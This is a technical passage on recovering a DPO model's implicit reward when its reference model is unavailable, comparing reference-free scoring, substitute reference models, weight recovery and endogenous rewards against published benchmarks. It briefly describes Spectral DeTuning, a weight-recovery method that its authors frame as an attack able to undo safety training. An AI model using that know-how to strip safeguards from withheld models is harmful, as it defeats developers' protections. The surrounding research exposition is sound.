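The 42% is below chance, probably because chosen responses tend to be longer in preference data and a sum of log-probabilities falls with every token. Dividing by length removes most of this penalty, which explains why the figures rise by 11 or 12 points. They are still close to chance, though, because the average includes the reference model's log-probabilities for the text.

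In the worked example, dividing by length happens to give the right order, with A averaging −1.4 per token and B averaging −1.5. But if B's log-probability of −30 had been spread over 25 tokens instead of 20, its average would be −1.2 and B would rank first, even though the implicit rewards would still be 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B.

Another option is to assume that the missing reference model gave every token equal probability. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) notes that a KL penalty against a uniform policy turns into ordinary entropy regularisation, which rewards randomness without favouring any particular action. Assuming a uniform reference gives the same ranking as setting π_ref to 1 for every response if the responses have equal length, but the two methods can disagree completely if the lengths differ. A model that chooses uniformly among 100,000 tokens gives each token a log-probability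 of about −11.5, which makes long responses extremely unlikely. Dividing by its probabilities therefore adds about 11.5 to a response's score for every token it contains.

| Score for the same policy | Response A | Response B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the true reference model | 8 | 3 | A |
| Policy log-probability, summed | −42 | −30 | B |
| Policy log-probability, per token | −1.4 | −1.5 | A |
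| Log-ratio to a uniform model with 100,000 tokens | 303 | 200 | A |
| Log-ratio to a wrong reference model (−44, −36) | 2 | 6 | B |

Three of these scores use only the policy and an assumption about how to handle length. They give different rankings, and the two that rank A first do so for reasons unrelated to the preference data. With the uniform model, almost any longer response would score higher.

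*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) defines a reward that depends only on the policy, for training without a reference model. This reward is a constant times the sum of the policy's log-probability and a term that depends only on the prompt. When the objective includes a reference model, the paper uses a different implicit reward. So in theory, the policy's log-probability is a reasonable reward for some training methods, but not for DPO, which uses a reference model.

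### What RewardBench measured

The broadest test of reference-free scoring comes from RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024), which scored 14 DPO models with and without a reference model. Newer models have since replaced those tested. Removing the reference model lowered every model's average ranking accuracy, by between 4.5 and 18.0 percentage points. The table covers six of the 14 models, and its last four columns show the change after removing the reference model.

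| Model | Average with reference | Average without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B β | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
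| OLMo 7B Instruct | 69.7 | 60.0 | −6.1 | −13.7 | −25.3 | +6.1 |

Without the reference model, all 14 averages fall between 59.6% and 66.8%. These scores are better than guessing, but they are too close together to show most of the differences between the models. Qwen 1.5 7B Chat ranked eleventh of the 14 with a reference model and first without one. Someone who used reference-free scores to pick the best reward model from a set of DPO models could easily pick the wrong one.

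Results also differed greatly by type of question, which the averages don't show. Safety scores fell for every model, while Reasoning scores rose for 11 of the 14. A length penalty can't explain this on its own. Lambert and colleagues warn that summing log-probabilities without normalising them penalises long responses, but they built RewardBench so that the chosen responses are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. A preference for short text should therefore help more often than it hurts.

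Fluency fits the Reasoning results better. Many of these pairs consist of correct code and a copy with a bug, which may differ by only one or two tokens. Their length and style are nearly identical, so the comparison depends mainly on how improbable the bug is under the model. A model that has learned to program may assign the correct version a higher probability even before preference training. The reference model's log-probability then helps identify the correct version, and subtracting it removes that help. This would explain how the Nous Hermes model gained 13.7 points. A good reference-free score on code is therefore weak evidence of having recovered the DPO reward, since the score may reflect what the model learned in pretraining.

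On Safety, the same tendency seems to have the opposite effect. The section has 740 prompts, and the right choice is a refusal for 490 of them and a helpful answer for the other 250. A scorer that always chose the answer over the refusal would get 34%. The Nous Hermes model scored 82.3% on Safety in the benchmark's main results, so a fall of 48.7 points would also put it at about 34%. The same subtraction gives 37% to 47% for the Tülu, Zephyr, Mixtral, Qwen and OLMo models, all below chance. These are rough estimates, because the averages in the two sets of results differ by up to about 4 points for the same model.

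One plausible explanation is that complying with a request is a more predictable continuation of the text than refusing. Training may have made refusals much more likely, but this is visible only in the ratio to the reference model's probabilities. Refusals are usually short, so a plain length penalty should have favored them. Whatever the cause, reference-free scores from these models would be a poor choice for filtering out harmful responses.

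### The Qwen chat models

The three Qwen 1.5 chat models are the main exception to the pattern. Removing the reference model raised the Chat score by 25.1 points for the 72B model, 30.7 for the 14B and 35.8 for the 7B. One explanation is that the benchmark paired them with the wrong reference model, since the developers had not made clear which one they used.

The Chat scores give this some support. With a reference model, the Qwen models reached only 54% to 62% in the main results, on pairs where the Tülu 2 models reached about 96% or more. Adding the gains from removing the reference model puts the Qwen models at about 87% to 89%, compared with 81% to 89% for the Tülu, Zephyr, Mixtral, Nous Hermes and OLMo models by the same calculation. So the Qwen models look unusual only when the reference model is used.

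Other results make a simple mismatch a less convincing explanation. With the same reference models, the Qwen policies scored 86% to 90% on Reasoning and had some of the best Chat Hard scores among the DPO models. Removing the reference model lowered their Chat Hard scores by about 30 points. A completely unsuitable reference model should have lowered scores in these categories too. Mixtral's reference model was also undocumented, yet Mixtral had the highest average of the 14 models with a reference model and lost the most without one, which suggests that the benchmark's choice was close enough in that case.

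The Qwen reference models may have been partly wrong, perhaps an earlier checkpoint from the same family. Qwen's preference data may also have rewarded something other than what the Chat pairs test. Lambert and colleagues suggest that difficulty generalising to unfamiliar data is the likely reason larger Qwen models didn't consistently score higher. A mismatched reference model is still a reasonable guess, but nobody can confirm it without knowing which checkpoint Qwen's developers used.

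### A cleaner comparison in RM-Bench

A test with a known reference model avoids this problem. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used models from the Tülu 2.5 series, whose developers had trained both a DPO model and an explicit reward model on each of several preference datasets. It scored each DPO model with and without its reference model, Tülu 2 13B, and compared both results with those of the explicit reward model trained on the same data.

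| Preference dataset | DPO without reference | Explicit reward model | DPO with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange | 53.6% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| Nectar | 44.6% | 54.1% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 57.5% |

When the reference model was available, DPO beat the explicit reward model on all four datasets. Leaving out the reference model lowered DPO's scores by between 6.3 and 14.2 points, which was enough to put it behind the explicit reward model on all four.

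Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model is also why DPO did better than the explicit models, and they cite the drop without it as support. The drop shows that the DPO score needs its reference model, but not why the complete score beats a separately trained classifier. That could have other causes, such as differences in how the two kinds of training use the data. DPO's leads are also small, at 2.0 to 5.3 points. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts, which implies a sampling error of one or two points on each figure, so the smallest lead could be chance. The losses from removing the reference model are too large and consistent to be chance.

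Length probably matters more here than in RewardBench because of how the researchers built the pairs. For each chat, mathematics or coding prompt, GPT-4o wrote a correct response and one with an error. Safety pairs contrast a suitable refusal or answer with an unsuitable one. Each response appears in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the chat section, the average correct response has 40 tokens in the concise style and 351 in the detailed one. The researchers compare every style of the chosen response with every style of the rejected one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

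A score that simply favoured the shorter response would nearly always be right on the three "hard" comparisons, where the rejected response has the more elaborate style, and nearly always wrong on the three "easy" ones, where the chosen response is more elaborate. It would be right about half the time on the three comparisons within the same style, so its average would be close to 50%. The reference-free scores are near that, at 44.6% to 54.4%. Liu and colleagues describe the missing reference as a constant probability of 1, which leaves the policy's summed log-probability as the score, so we would expect a strong length effect. Their comparison contains only the averages, however, so we can't use it to separate the effect of length from that of fluency.

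The style results can at least show when a score depends heavily on length. Most reward models in the benchmark do better on the easy comparisons. Tülu 2 DPO 13B gets 86.9% on the easy ones and 37.7% on the hard ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, another DPO model, shows the reverse, with 57.5% on the easy ones and 69.4% on the hard ones. When *Reward Auditor* tested the same two models with expanded responses, SOLAR's confidence in the right answer dropped by 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for Tülu. SOLAR's preference data could have taught it to favour brevity, but a missing or unsuitable reference model could produce the same pattern. Finding this pattern in other scores is therefore a reason to check the reference model before drawing conclusions about the policy.

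Later work has more often accepted the lesson of these 2024 experiments than repeated them. *Reward Auditor*, from late 2025, still replaces a missing reference probability with 1, and its main results don't compare scores with and without a reference model. *RMGAP* requires both the policy and the reference model. In its tests, a newer model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, reached a ranking accuracy of 55.4% with its reference model, while the best explicit reward model reached 70.0%. On a benchmark that hard, a loss as large as those in RM-Bench would leave accuracy no better than chance. The algebra still applies to newer models, but the size of the loss depends on the policy, β and the test pairs, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how much a current model would lose.

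### When the reference model is wrong

A wrong reference model adds an error of β log(π_ref/π_wrong) to the reward, as the raw base model did in the adapter example. If the error is the same for two responses, their order stays the same. The ranking reverses when the errors favour the weaker response by more than the gap between the true rewards. With the wrong reference model from the table, the error is −0.6 for A and +0.3 for B. This shifts the comparison by 0.9 towards B, which reverses the ranking because A was ahead by only 0.5. Pairs with small reward gaps are therefore the most vulnerable, and an error that grows with length does the most harm when the responses differ in length.

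When Lambert and colleagues used "a similar but different base model" as the reference on RewardBench, ranking accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. That would make a wrong reference model worse than none, since average accuracies without a reference model were around 60% or higher.

One interpretation of this result, which the experiment did not test, is that without a reference model, the score still contains log π_ref, which can identify buggy code and other unlikely text. Dividing by another competent language model's probabilities removes much of this information, because that model also assigns buggy code a low probability. What remains is the DPO reward plus differences in the probabilities that the original and substitute reference models assign to particular wordings. Over hundreds of tokens, those differences can easily become larger than the reward.

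The result needs caution because the paper reports it in one sentence, with no table and without naming the models. "Similar" could describe two versions from one family or two unrelated models of the same size, which would be very different tests. The result is good evidence that a plausible-looking reference model can ruin the reward, but it doesn't show how closely a substitute must match the true one. A base model from the policy's own training history, for example, behaves much like the true reference model and may do considerably better.

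### Training methods that don't use a reference model

For some preference-trained models, the policy's own probability is the right score, because training compared the responses by that score. Meng and colleagues designed SimPO this way after noticing a mismatch in DPO. A DPO model learns from a ratio between two models, but when it later generates text, only the policy's probabilities matter. SimPO therefore uses the average log-probability as its reward:

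r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y|x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The loss for a preference pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − γ), where γ is the target margin between the chosen and rejected rewards. The margin affects training but isn't part of a response's reward, so someone ranking new responses can ignore it. They can also ignore β, which Meng and colleagues usually set between 2.0 and 2.5, far above the 0.1 common in DPO.

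Dividing by length is essential to the method. Without it, whenever the chosen response is longer, training has to raise its probability a lot to make up for the extra tokens. In the researchers' experiments, this led to longer and worse text.

Several other methods omit the reference model from their loss, but they don't all compare the same quantity. The table uses the formulas that Meng and colleagues collected.

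| Method | Score compared in the loss | Can the final weights supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | average log-probability, times β | yes |
| RRHF | average log-probability | yes |
| ORPO | log-odds of the average token probability | yes |
| CPO | summed log-probability, times β | yes |
| SLiC-HF | summed log-probability | yes |
| DPO, IPO, KTO, R-DPO | log-ratio to the reference model, with further terms in some methods | no |

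ORPO first computes p, the exponential of the average log-probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Its score is log(p / (1 − p)). With the averages from the worked example, −1.4 and −1.5, A's score is about −1.12 and B's is about −1.25. The score always rises with p, so ranking by the average log-probability gives the same order. But the gaps between scores differ from the gaps between average log-probabilities, which matters when combining the score with another reward.

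Knowing only that the developer used a "reference-free" method is therefore not enough to reconstruct the score. In the worked example, A would rank first if the policy came from SimPO, RRHF or ORPO, but B would rank first if it came from CPO or SLiC-HF, because those two methods use the sum.

The losses of RRHF, ORPO, CPO and SLiC-HF also include a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. This term raises the probabilities that serve as the score, whether or not the rejected response scores nearly as high. The score is still the one used in training, but the gap between two responses' scores reflects imitation as well as preference, so there is less reason to read σ of the gap as the share of people who would prefer one response to the other.

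Whether we need the reference model to compute the reward depends on the training method. Meng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and, separately, with SimPO. To compute the DPO model's reward, we need both its final weights and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is public, but for the SimPO model we need only the final weights. Dividing the SimPO model's probabilities by those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct would show how much SimPO changed the probability of each response, but it would not give the score that SimPO trained.

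Even with the right formula, the reward model may be poor. SimPO's loss directly trains the policy's likelihoods to follow the preferences, and Meng and colleagues report that these likelihoods rank held-out pairs more accurately than a DPO model's do. But the starting model can still influence the likelihoods even though the loss leaves it out. On responses unlike those in the preference data, the average log-probability may still mostly measure how familiar the text is. The paper's main results, up to 6.4 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, measure the quality of the text the models write, and a model can write well without reliably scoring text from other models.

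## Finding or building a substitute for the missing reference model

A DPO model's implicit reward depends on the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's, so anyone with only the final weights must get the reference probabilities elsewhere. The easiest option is to look for the real reference model, which takes some reading and loses no accuracy if it succeeds. The next options are the public base model, an SFT checkpoint retrained on published data, and weights reconstructed from several related models. Methods that use the final model alone are a last resort because they usually recover a different reward.

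### Tracing the true reference model

A reference model that seems to be missing may be public under another name. The developer may have uploaded the SFT checkpoint separately, or started DPO from another organisation's chat model.

The search is for the weights the developer loaded at the start of DPO. The model card is the obvious place to start, followed by the training configuration if the developer published one. If the configuration names the starting weights but no separate reference model, those weights were normally the reference too. An adapter's configuration file also names the model it attaches to, although the entry may only be a folder on the developer's machine. Other places to check are the paper's appendix, older versions of the repository and the developer's other uploads. If none of these identifies the weights, the developer may be willing to say which they were.

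When a search for the reference model fails, it has usually found a plausible relative, such as internlm2-7b in place of internlm2-base-7b. If the developer trained DPO with a LoRA adapter, subtracting a candidate's weights from the policy's can help detect this mistake. With the true reference model, the difference should be a low-rank matrix in every layer that the adapter changed. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. Merging an adapter of rank 64 changes a weight matrix by a matrix of rank 64 at most, whereas two unrelated 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrices normally differ by a matrix of rank 4,096.

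Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, used this property to identify a model that came from a different base. They mixed a fine-tuned version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 into a set of models that came from version 1.5. The 1.4 model's weights differed from those of every other model by a full-rank matrix, while the 1.5 models differed from each other by low-rank matrices.

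A base model can come close to passing the same test. If SFT and DPO each added an adapter of rank 64, the policy differs from the base model by a matrix of rank up to 128, so the exact rank matters. Rounding adds a little noise in every direction, so in practice you estimate the rank by counting the singular values (the sizes of the directions) that come before a sharp drop. The test doesn't work after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight independently. In that case, it's better to check whether the candidate reproduces the rewards in the developer's training logs.

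### Using the base model as the reference

If the SFT checkpoint isn't public, the base model often is. It is the exact reference if the developer ran DPO directly on it. Otherwise, dividing by the base model's probabilities measures everything that happened after pretraining:

log(π_final / π_base) = log(π_SFT / π_base) + log(π_DPO / π_SFT) + log(π_final / π_DPO)

The middle term, multiplied by β, is the DPO reward. The last term is zero if DPO was the final stage. The SFT term is rarely zero and can be larger than the DPO term. In the table, responses A and B have the same probabilities under the policy and SFT checkpoint as before, and their log-probabilities under the base model are −70 and −65.

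| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the base model | −70 | −65 |
| Log-probability under the SFT checkpoint | −50 | −33 |
| Log-probability under the DPO policy | −42 | −30 |
| Change from SFT | 20 | 32 |
| Change from DPO | 8 | 3 |
| Total change since the base model | 28 | 35 |

DPO favored A by 5, but SFT had already favored B by 12, so B's total is 7 higher. With β = 0.1, someone who treated the totals as rewards would predict that people choose B 67% of the time, although the DPO reward favors A. Dividing by length doesn't help here, because B's total is also higher per token.

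Using the base model as the reference ranks two responses correctly if SFT favored the same response as DPO, or favored the other by a smaller margin. This is more likely when the responses are similar in length and style, such as two samples from the same model, because SFT will have changed their probabilities in similar ways. It is less likely when only one response resembles the SFT demonstrations, because SFT can make a typical assistant's answer much more probable whether or not the preference data favored it.

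The SFT term may also help the score rank responses well, since developers choose demonstrations for their quality. High ranking accuracy with the base model as the reference might therefore come mostly from SFT, which makes it weak evidence that the score contains the DPO preferences.

Using the base model as the reference takes only one more forward pass per response, but the chat template can distort the log-ratio. Pretraining may have included few or no examples of the markers that separate turns, so the base model can give them almost no probability. If it gives an end-of-turn marker a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the policy gives it 0.9, that token adds 18.3 to the log-ratio. When two responses are compared, most of this cancels if both end with the marker in similar contexts, but not if a length limit cut one of them off. The base model also can't score any tokens that the developer added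 to the vocabulary after pretraining.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, where they used the ratio of a fine-tuned model's probabilities to its starting model's as part of a reward for writing. They added a small constant to both probabilities before dividing. With a constant of 0.0001, the marker in the example would add 9.1 instead of 18.3. The result is no longer an exact log-ratio, so it is worth checking whether a few tokens dominate the total before adding the constant.

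### Models with no single correct reference

For some final models, even a complete archive of checkpoints doesn't contain one correct reference. Reinforcement learning after DPO is a common reason. Suppose this stage penalised drift from the DPO checkpoint with its own setting, β_RL. By the same algebra as before, the implicit rewards of the two stages add up to

β_DPO log(π_DPO / π_SFT) + β_RL log(π_final / π_DPO)

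If the two β values are equal, the combined reward is β log(π_final/π_SFT), so the SFT checkpoint is the right reference for it. If they differ, no single ratio between the final model and an earlier one generally gives the combined reward. If the developer used no KL penalty during reinforcement learning, there is no β_RL to put in the formula. The ratio for that stage still measures how the stage changed the probabilities, but it isn't the reward from a KL-penalised objective. The SFT checkpoint can't isolate the DPO reward in any of these cases, because the ratio to it also includes the changes from reinforcement learning.

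Several rounds of DPO cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the first round, with β = 0.1, raises the log-probability of A by 8 and that of B by 3. A second round, with β = 0.5 and new preference data, raises A by 1 and B by 3. A has gained 9 in total and B 6, so the ratio to the SFT checkpoint ranks A first. But the summed rewards are 1.3 for A and 1.8 for B, which ranks B first. The ratio to the checkpoint from the end of the first round also ranks B first, but it reflects only the second set of preferences.

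Updating the reference model during training, as in the TRL option described earlier, makes one run resemble many short rounds. Comparing the final model with the starting checkpoint then gives the total change over the run, while the last version of the reference model applies only to the final training steps.

Some developers also make the final model by averaging the weights of several checkpoints. The averaged model's log-probabilities are not the averages of the checkpoints' log-probabilities, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. If all the checkpoints came from DPO runs with the same reference model, that model is still a sensible denominator, although no DPO run trained the averaged policy directly. If the runs used different reference models, none is the obvious choice.

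In all these cases, you can still divide the final model's probabilities by those of any earlier checkpoint. The ratio measures how the model has changed since that checkpoint, which may be useful even though it isn't the reward from a particular DPO run.

### Retraining the SFT checkpoint

If the base model and the SFT data are public, someone can train a new SFT checkpoint and use it as the reference. This removes most of the SFT term, which is the main problem with using the base model. The new run should copy the original as closely as possible, including the chat template, dataset proportions, learning rate, number of epochs and whether the loss covered the prompt tokens.

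The compute needed for SFT depends on the size of the model and the dataset, but research groups do run it repeatedly. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B fifteen times with LoRA, each time on a different random 80% of a public dataset of conversations. Repeating full fine-tuning on a much larger model would take far more compute.

Retraining with identical data and settings usually won't produce identical weights, because the order of the examples and other random choices differ between runs. How much this matters depends on whether the errors cancel. Suppose the retrained model's log-probabilities are off by about 0.2 per token, independently and in random directions. Over the 50 tokens of A and B, the typical error in the gap is 0.2 × √50, or about 1.4. The true gap is 5, so A would very likely still score higher than B. But if the retrained model's log-probability is 0.2 too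 high on every token of A, A's log-ratio falls from 8 to 2, below B's 3.

Underestimating the reference model's probabilities is therefore the greater danger, and missing data can easily cause it. For example, a developer might publish most of the SFT data but withhold a licensed set of mathematics problems. A model retrained on the published data would then assign lower probabilities to correct mathematical solutions than the original SFT checkpoint did, which would inflate the rewards computed for those solutions.

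Training two or three copies of the substitute with different random seeds shows how much of the ranking depends on chance. If the copies often disagree about which response in a pair ranks higher, the reward for those pairs isn't reliable. Agreement is only partly reassuring, because all the copies would share any errors caused by the missing data.

In many DPO projects, the SFT checkpoint wrote both responses in each preference pair, so published preference data can contain samples from the missing reference model. Fine-tuning the base model on all of these responses, including the rejected ones, would move its probabilities towards the reference model's. Training only on the chosen responses would build some of the preferences into the reward's denominator and weaken the reward. Fine-tuning on the dataset needs enough samples to cover the kinds of text the user wants to score, and it fails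 if other models wrote the responses.

If the preference data is public, one can also run DPO again from the retrained checkpoint. This produces a new policy whose exact reference model is known, and may well be the best choice for someone who just needs a reward model. But the reward comes from the new policy, so it is only indirect evidence of what the released model learned.

### Recovering earlier weights from several variants

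If the training data are private, the missing weights can sometimes be reconstructed. LoRA training adds a low-rank matrix M to a weight matrix W. Once the developer merges the adapter, the release contains only the sum, W + M, which isn't enough to determine W and M separately. But if a developer has trained several adapters on the same starting model, the merged variants all contain the same W and different versions of M.

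The method of Horwitz and colleagues, Spectral DeTuning, looks for the shared matrix that leaves only a low-rank change in each variant. For n variants with weights W′₁ to W′ₙ, it solves

minimise Σ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², where each Mᵢ has rank at most r

The algorithm first estimates W as the average of the variants. It subtracts this estimate from each variant and keeps only the r largest directions of the difference as its estimate of that variant's M. Then it subtracts each M from its variant, averages the results to get a better estimate of W, and repeats. It treats every layer separately and needs neither training data nor text generation. The user doesn't have to know the adapters' ranks, because they can be estimated from the ranks of the differences between variants. The researchers report that this estimate was right in hundreds of tests.

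In the main experiments, the method used 5 variants each for an image classifier and Stable Diffusion, 12 for Mistral-7B after SFT, and 8 for Mistral-7B after DPO. With the 8 DPO variants, the recovered weights had a typical squared error of around 10⁻²², compared with around 10⁻¹⁰ for the weights of a single variant without recovery. The recovered model also wrote text very similar to the original's. The computation took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards, so the hard part is finding enough suitable variants.

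Spectral DeTuning recovers the weights that its input variants share, which are those of the DPO reference model only if every variant was trained from the same SFT checkpoint. According to the appendix, the researchers first trained fifteen SFT models from Mistral-7B and then trained each of them further with DPO. In that case, the DPO variants share only the base model's weights, which were already public. The reported distances don't fit this description well, because the DPO variants are closer to the original weights than the SFT variants are, even though they should contain the changes from both stages. The experiment is strong evidence that the method can recover shared weights, but weaker evidence that it can supply a missing DPO reference model.

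Rounding could also be an obstacle. For a weight near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, but the typical change in a weight among the Mistral DPO variants was about 0.00001. Saving the merged weights in bfloat16 could therefore distort or erase much of the low-rank change. If the adapter is published separately and the model it attaches to is available, the user can avoid this problem by leaving the adapter off.

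This method fails after full fine-tuning. Without a limit on the rank of M, any choice of W fits the variants perfectly, since M can make up the whole difference. Horwitz and colleagues say this is probably the hardest case and leave it to future research, without showing that recovery is impossible. High-rank adapters also make recovery harder. In tests on the image classifier with a fixed number of variants, the error rose steeply when the rank increased from 16 to 32.

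The researchers present Spectral DeTuning as an attack because it can undo safety training. A developer who withheld an SFT checkpoint to prevent this would probably object to anyone recovering it, even if only to compute rewards.

### Reading a reward from the final model's logits

Some recent methods appear to avoid the need for a reference model by deriving a reward from a single model. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward, which they call the endogenous reward. Their method uses the logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities.

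They treat the logit of token a after text s as a value Q(s, a), meaning the total reward to expect after choosing that token. The value of the text itself is

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary and α is a temperature. If Q(s, a) includes both the reward for the current token and the value of what follows, subtracting the value of what follows leaves the token's reward. This step is called the inverse soft Bellman operator:

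r(s_h, a_h) = Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_h+1)

Since α log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the same reward can also be written as

r(s_h, a_h) = α log π(a_h|s_h) + V(s_h) − V(s_h+1)

When we add up the rewards over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving

r(x, y) = α log π(y|x) + V(x)

V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the endogenous reward gives the same ranking as the policy's summed log-probability, with B ahead of A.

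This is consistent with the earlier result that a policy alone doesn't determine a reward, because the method also assumes that an expert wrote the training text while maximising a reward plus a bonus for randomness, with no reference model involved. Under that assumption, the policy does determine how responses to the same prompt compare in reward. Li, Xu and colleagues state that even complete knowledge of the expert's policy wouldn't be enough to recover the true reward, since many rewards produce the same behaviour.

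DPO's objective includes a reference model, so with α set to DPO's β, the endogenous reward gives the same gap between two responses as the DPO reward only if the reference model assigned both the same probability. Nobody can check this without the reference model.

The rewards for single tokens are even less certain. Adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so next-token training doesn't determine V. But this shift changes the difference between V(s_h) and V(s_h+1), and therefore the token's reward. Two models with identical token probabilities can therefore have different endogenous token rewards.

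Li, Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the preferences predicted by the endogenous reward can be from the true ones. The limit is αHε/2, where H is the length of the response and ε is the largest difference between the model's and the expert's log-probabilities for any token. For a 200-token response with α at 1, an error of 0.01 raises the limit to 1, the largest distance possible, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers only models trained by next-token prediction, and DPO uses a different objective.

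The experimental results are better than one would expect from the theory. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method reached a ranking accuracy of 70.2% on RM-Bench, about the same as the 70.1% of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model. The DPO models tested without a reference model in the previous section reached at most 54.4% on the same benchmark. The method's accuracy was 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code.

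The formula alone doesn't explain such a high score. A reward that favours short responses should do better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons than on its easy ones, but the endogenous reward got 86.9% on the easy comparisons and 49.4% on the hard ones. The instructions in the prompt may explain part of the high score. The researchers say a user can direct the reward with a question or a system prompt, so a careful prompt could make good responses more probable than the question alone would.

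In another experiment, the researchers gave the same model four system prompts, each describing the preferences of a different field. With the entertainment prompt, the model correctly ranked 72.1% of the entertainment pairs but only 30.4% of the academic ones. With the academic prompt, it correctly ranked 76.9% of the academic pairs. This flexibility could be useful in a general-purpose judge, but it is a drawback for recovering what DPO rewarded, because the result depends on the user's instructions.

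The reward is also somewhat useful for training. Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using the model itself to reward its solutions, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In the example they print, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from keeping the model on topic, which doesn't require a reward that can tell good reasoning from bad.

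Later researchers found problems with this kind of training. Wang and colleagues point out that a model maximises its log-probability at each step by always choosing the most likely token. In their writing experiments, this led to repetitive, formulaic text. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that the endogenous reward measures how likely a chain of reasoning is, not whether it is sound. To address this, they sample several solutions and favour the reasoning found in those that pass a check.

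The correction that Wang and colleagues chose brings back an earlier checkpoint. For each token, their reward is

r = log π_s + k(1 − π_s)^λ log(π_s / π_b)

Here π_s is a model fine-tuned on good writing and π_b is the same model before that fine-tuning. The constants k and λ control the size of the correction and how quickly it fades for tokens that π_s already finds likely. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this reward beat training it with log π_s alone on all nine writing measures, by 0.1 to 3.2 points, with language models as judges. The experiment didn't involve DPO, but it suggests that comparing with an earlier model provides useful information that the final probabilities lack.

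### Rewards from supervised fine-tuning

SFT also changes the probabilities of responses, and Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use those changes as a reward. Like the work on endogenous rewards, their theory treats an SFT model's log-probabilities as rewards for single tokens, combined with changes in the value of the text. They don't use the log-probability directly, though, because training would then favor short responses. Instead they subtract the log-probability under a baseline model:

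r(s, a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

The baseline π_half is a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT. The formula measures what the second half of SFT made more likely, though it looks like DPO's implicit reward with β = 1. The researchers chose this baseline because it removes most of the length bias, reduces the variance of the reward and focuses on what the model was still learning. Further training with the reward improved on the SFT model in instruction-following tests for four pretrained models.

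In one example, the researchers took a correct solution to an arithmetic problem and changed the overtime rate from 1.2 to 2.2 times the regular rate. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the scores of most other tokens changed little. Like the job example from the DPO research, this is a single, deliberately altered case, which limits it as evidence.

A different baseline gives a different reward, even with the same SFT model. Suppose the finished SFT model gives A and B log-probabilities of −50 and −33, and the halfway checkpoint gives them −58 and −38. With the checkpoint as the baseline, A's reward is 8 and B's is 5. With the base model as the baseline, the rewards are 20 and 32, so B's is now higher. The theory doesn't determine which baseline is right. Li, Vu and colleagues show that the recovered reward is stable if the objective includes a penalty that singles out one of the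 many possible rewards, but their proof that SFT is a form of inverse reinforcement learning uses no such penalty.

This method has two drawbacks for a released DPO model. It needs a checkpoint from the middle of SFT, which developers are even less likely to publish than the final SFT checkpoint. Its reward also comes from the demonstrations and includes nothing from the preference pairs. Replacing π_SFT with the final DPO policy would mix the DPO term with the second half of SFT, much like the mixture from using the base model.

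### Inverse reinforcement learning on a released model

Another option is to train a new reward model on text that the released model generates. Inverse reinforcement learning suits this task in principle. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process in which only the reward is unknown, because the effect of choosing a token is always to add it to the text.

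Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested the idea on small models whose reward they knew. They trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, using reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. Their new reward model scores a response y as wᵀh(y) + b, where h(y) is a language model's internal representation of the response. Training adjusts w and b so that outputs from the model after reinforcement learning score higher than outputs from the model before it, and penalises pairs in the wrong order twice as heavily.

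The reward model recovered from the smaller model correctly classified 84.2% of texts as toxic or non-toxic, and the one from the larger model 88.5%, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%. In a simpler test with sentences such as "The {entity} is {adjective}", the recovered reward identified 90% of the target examples, but its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.40. It could separate the two groups fairly well but did not reproduce the finer order within them.

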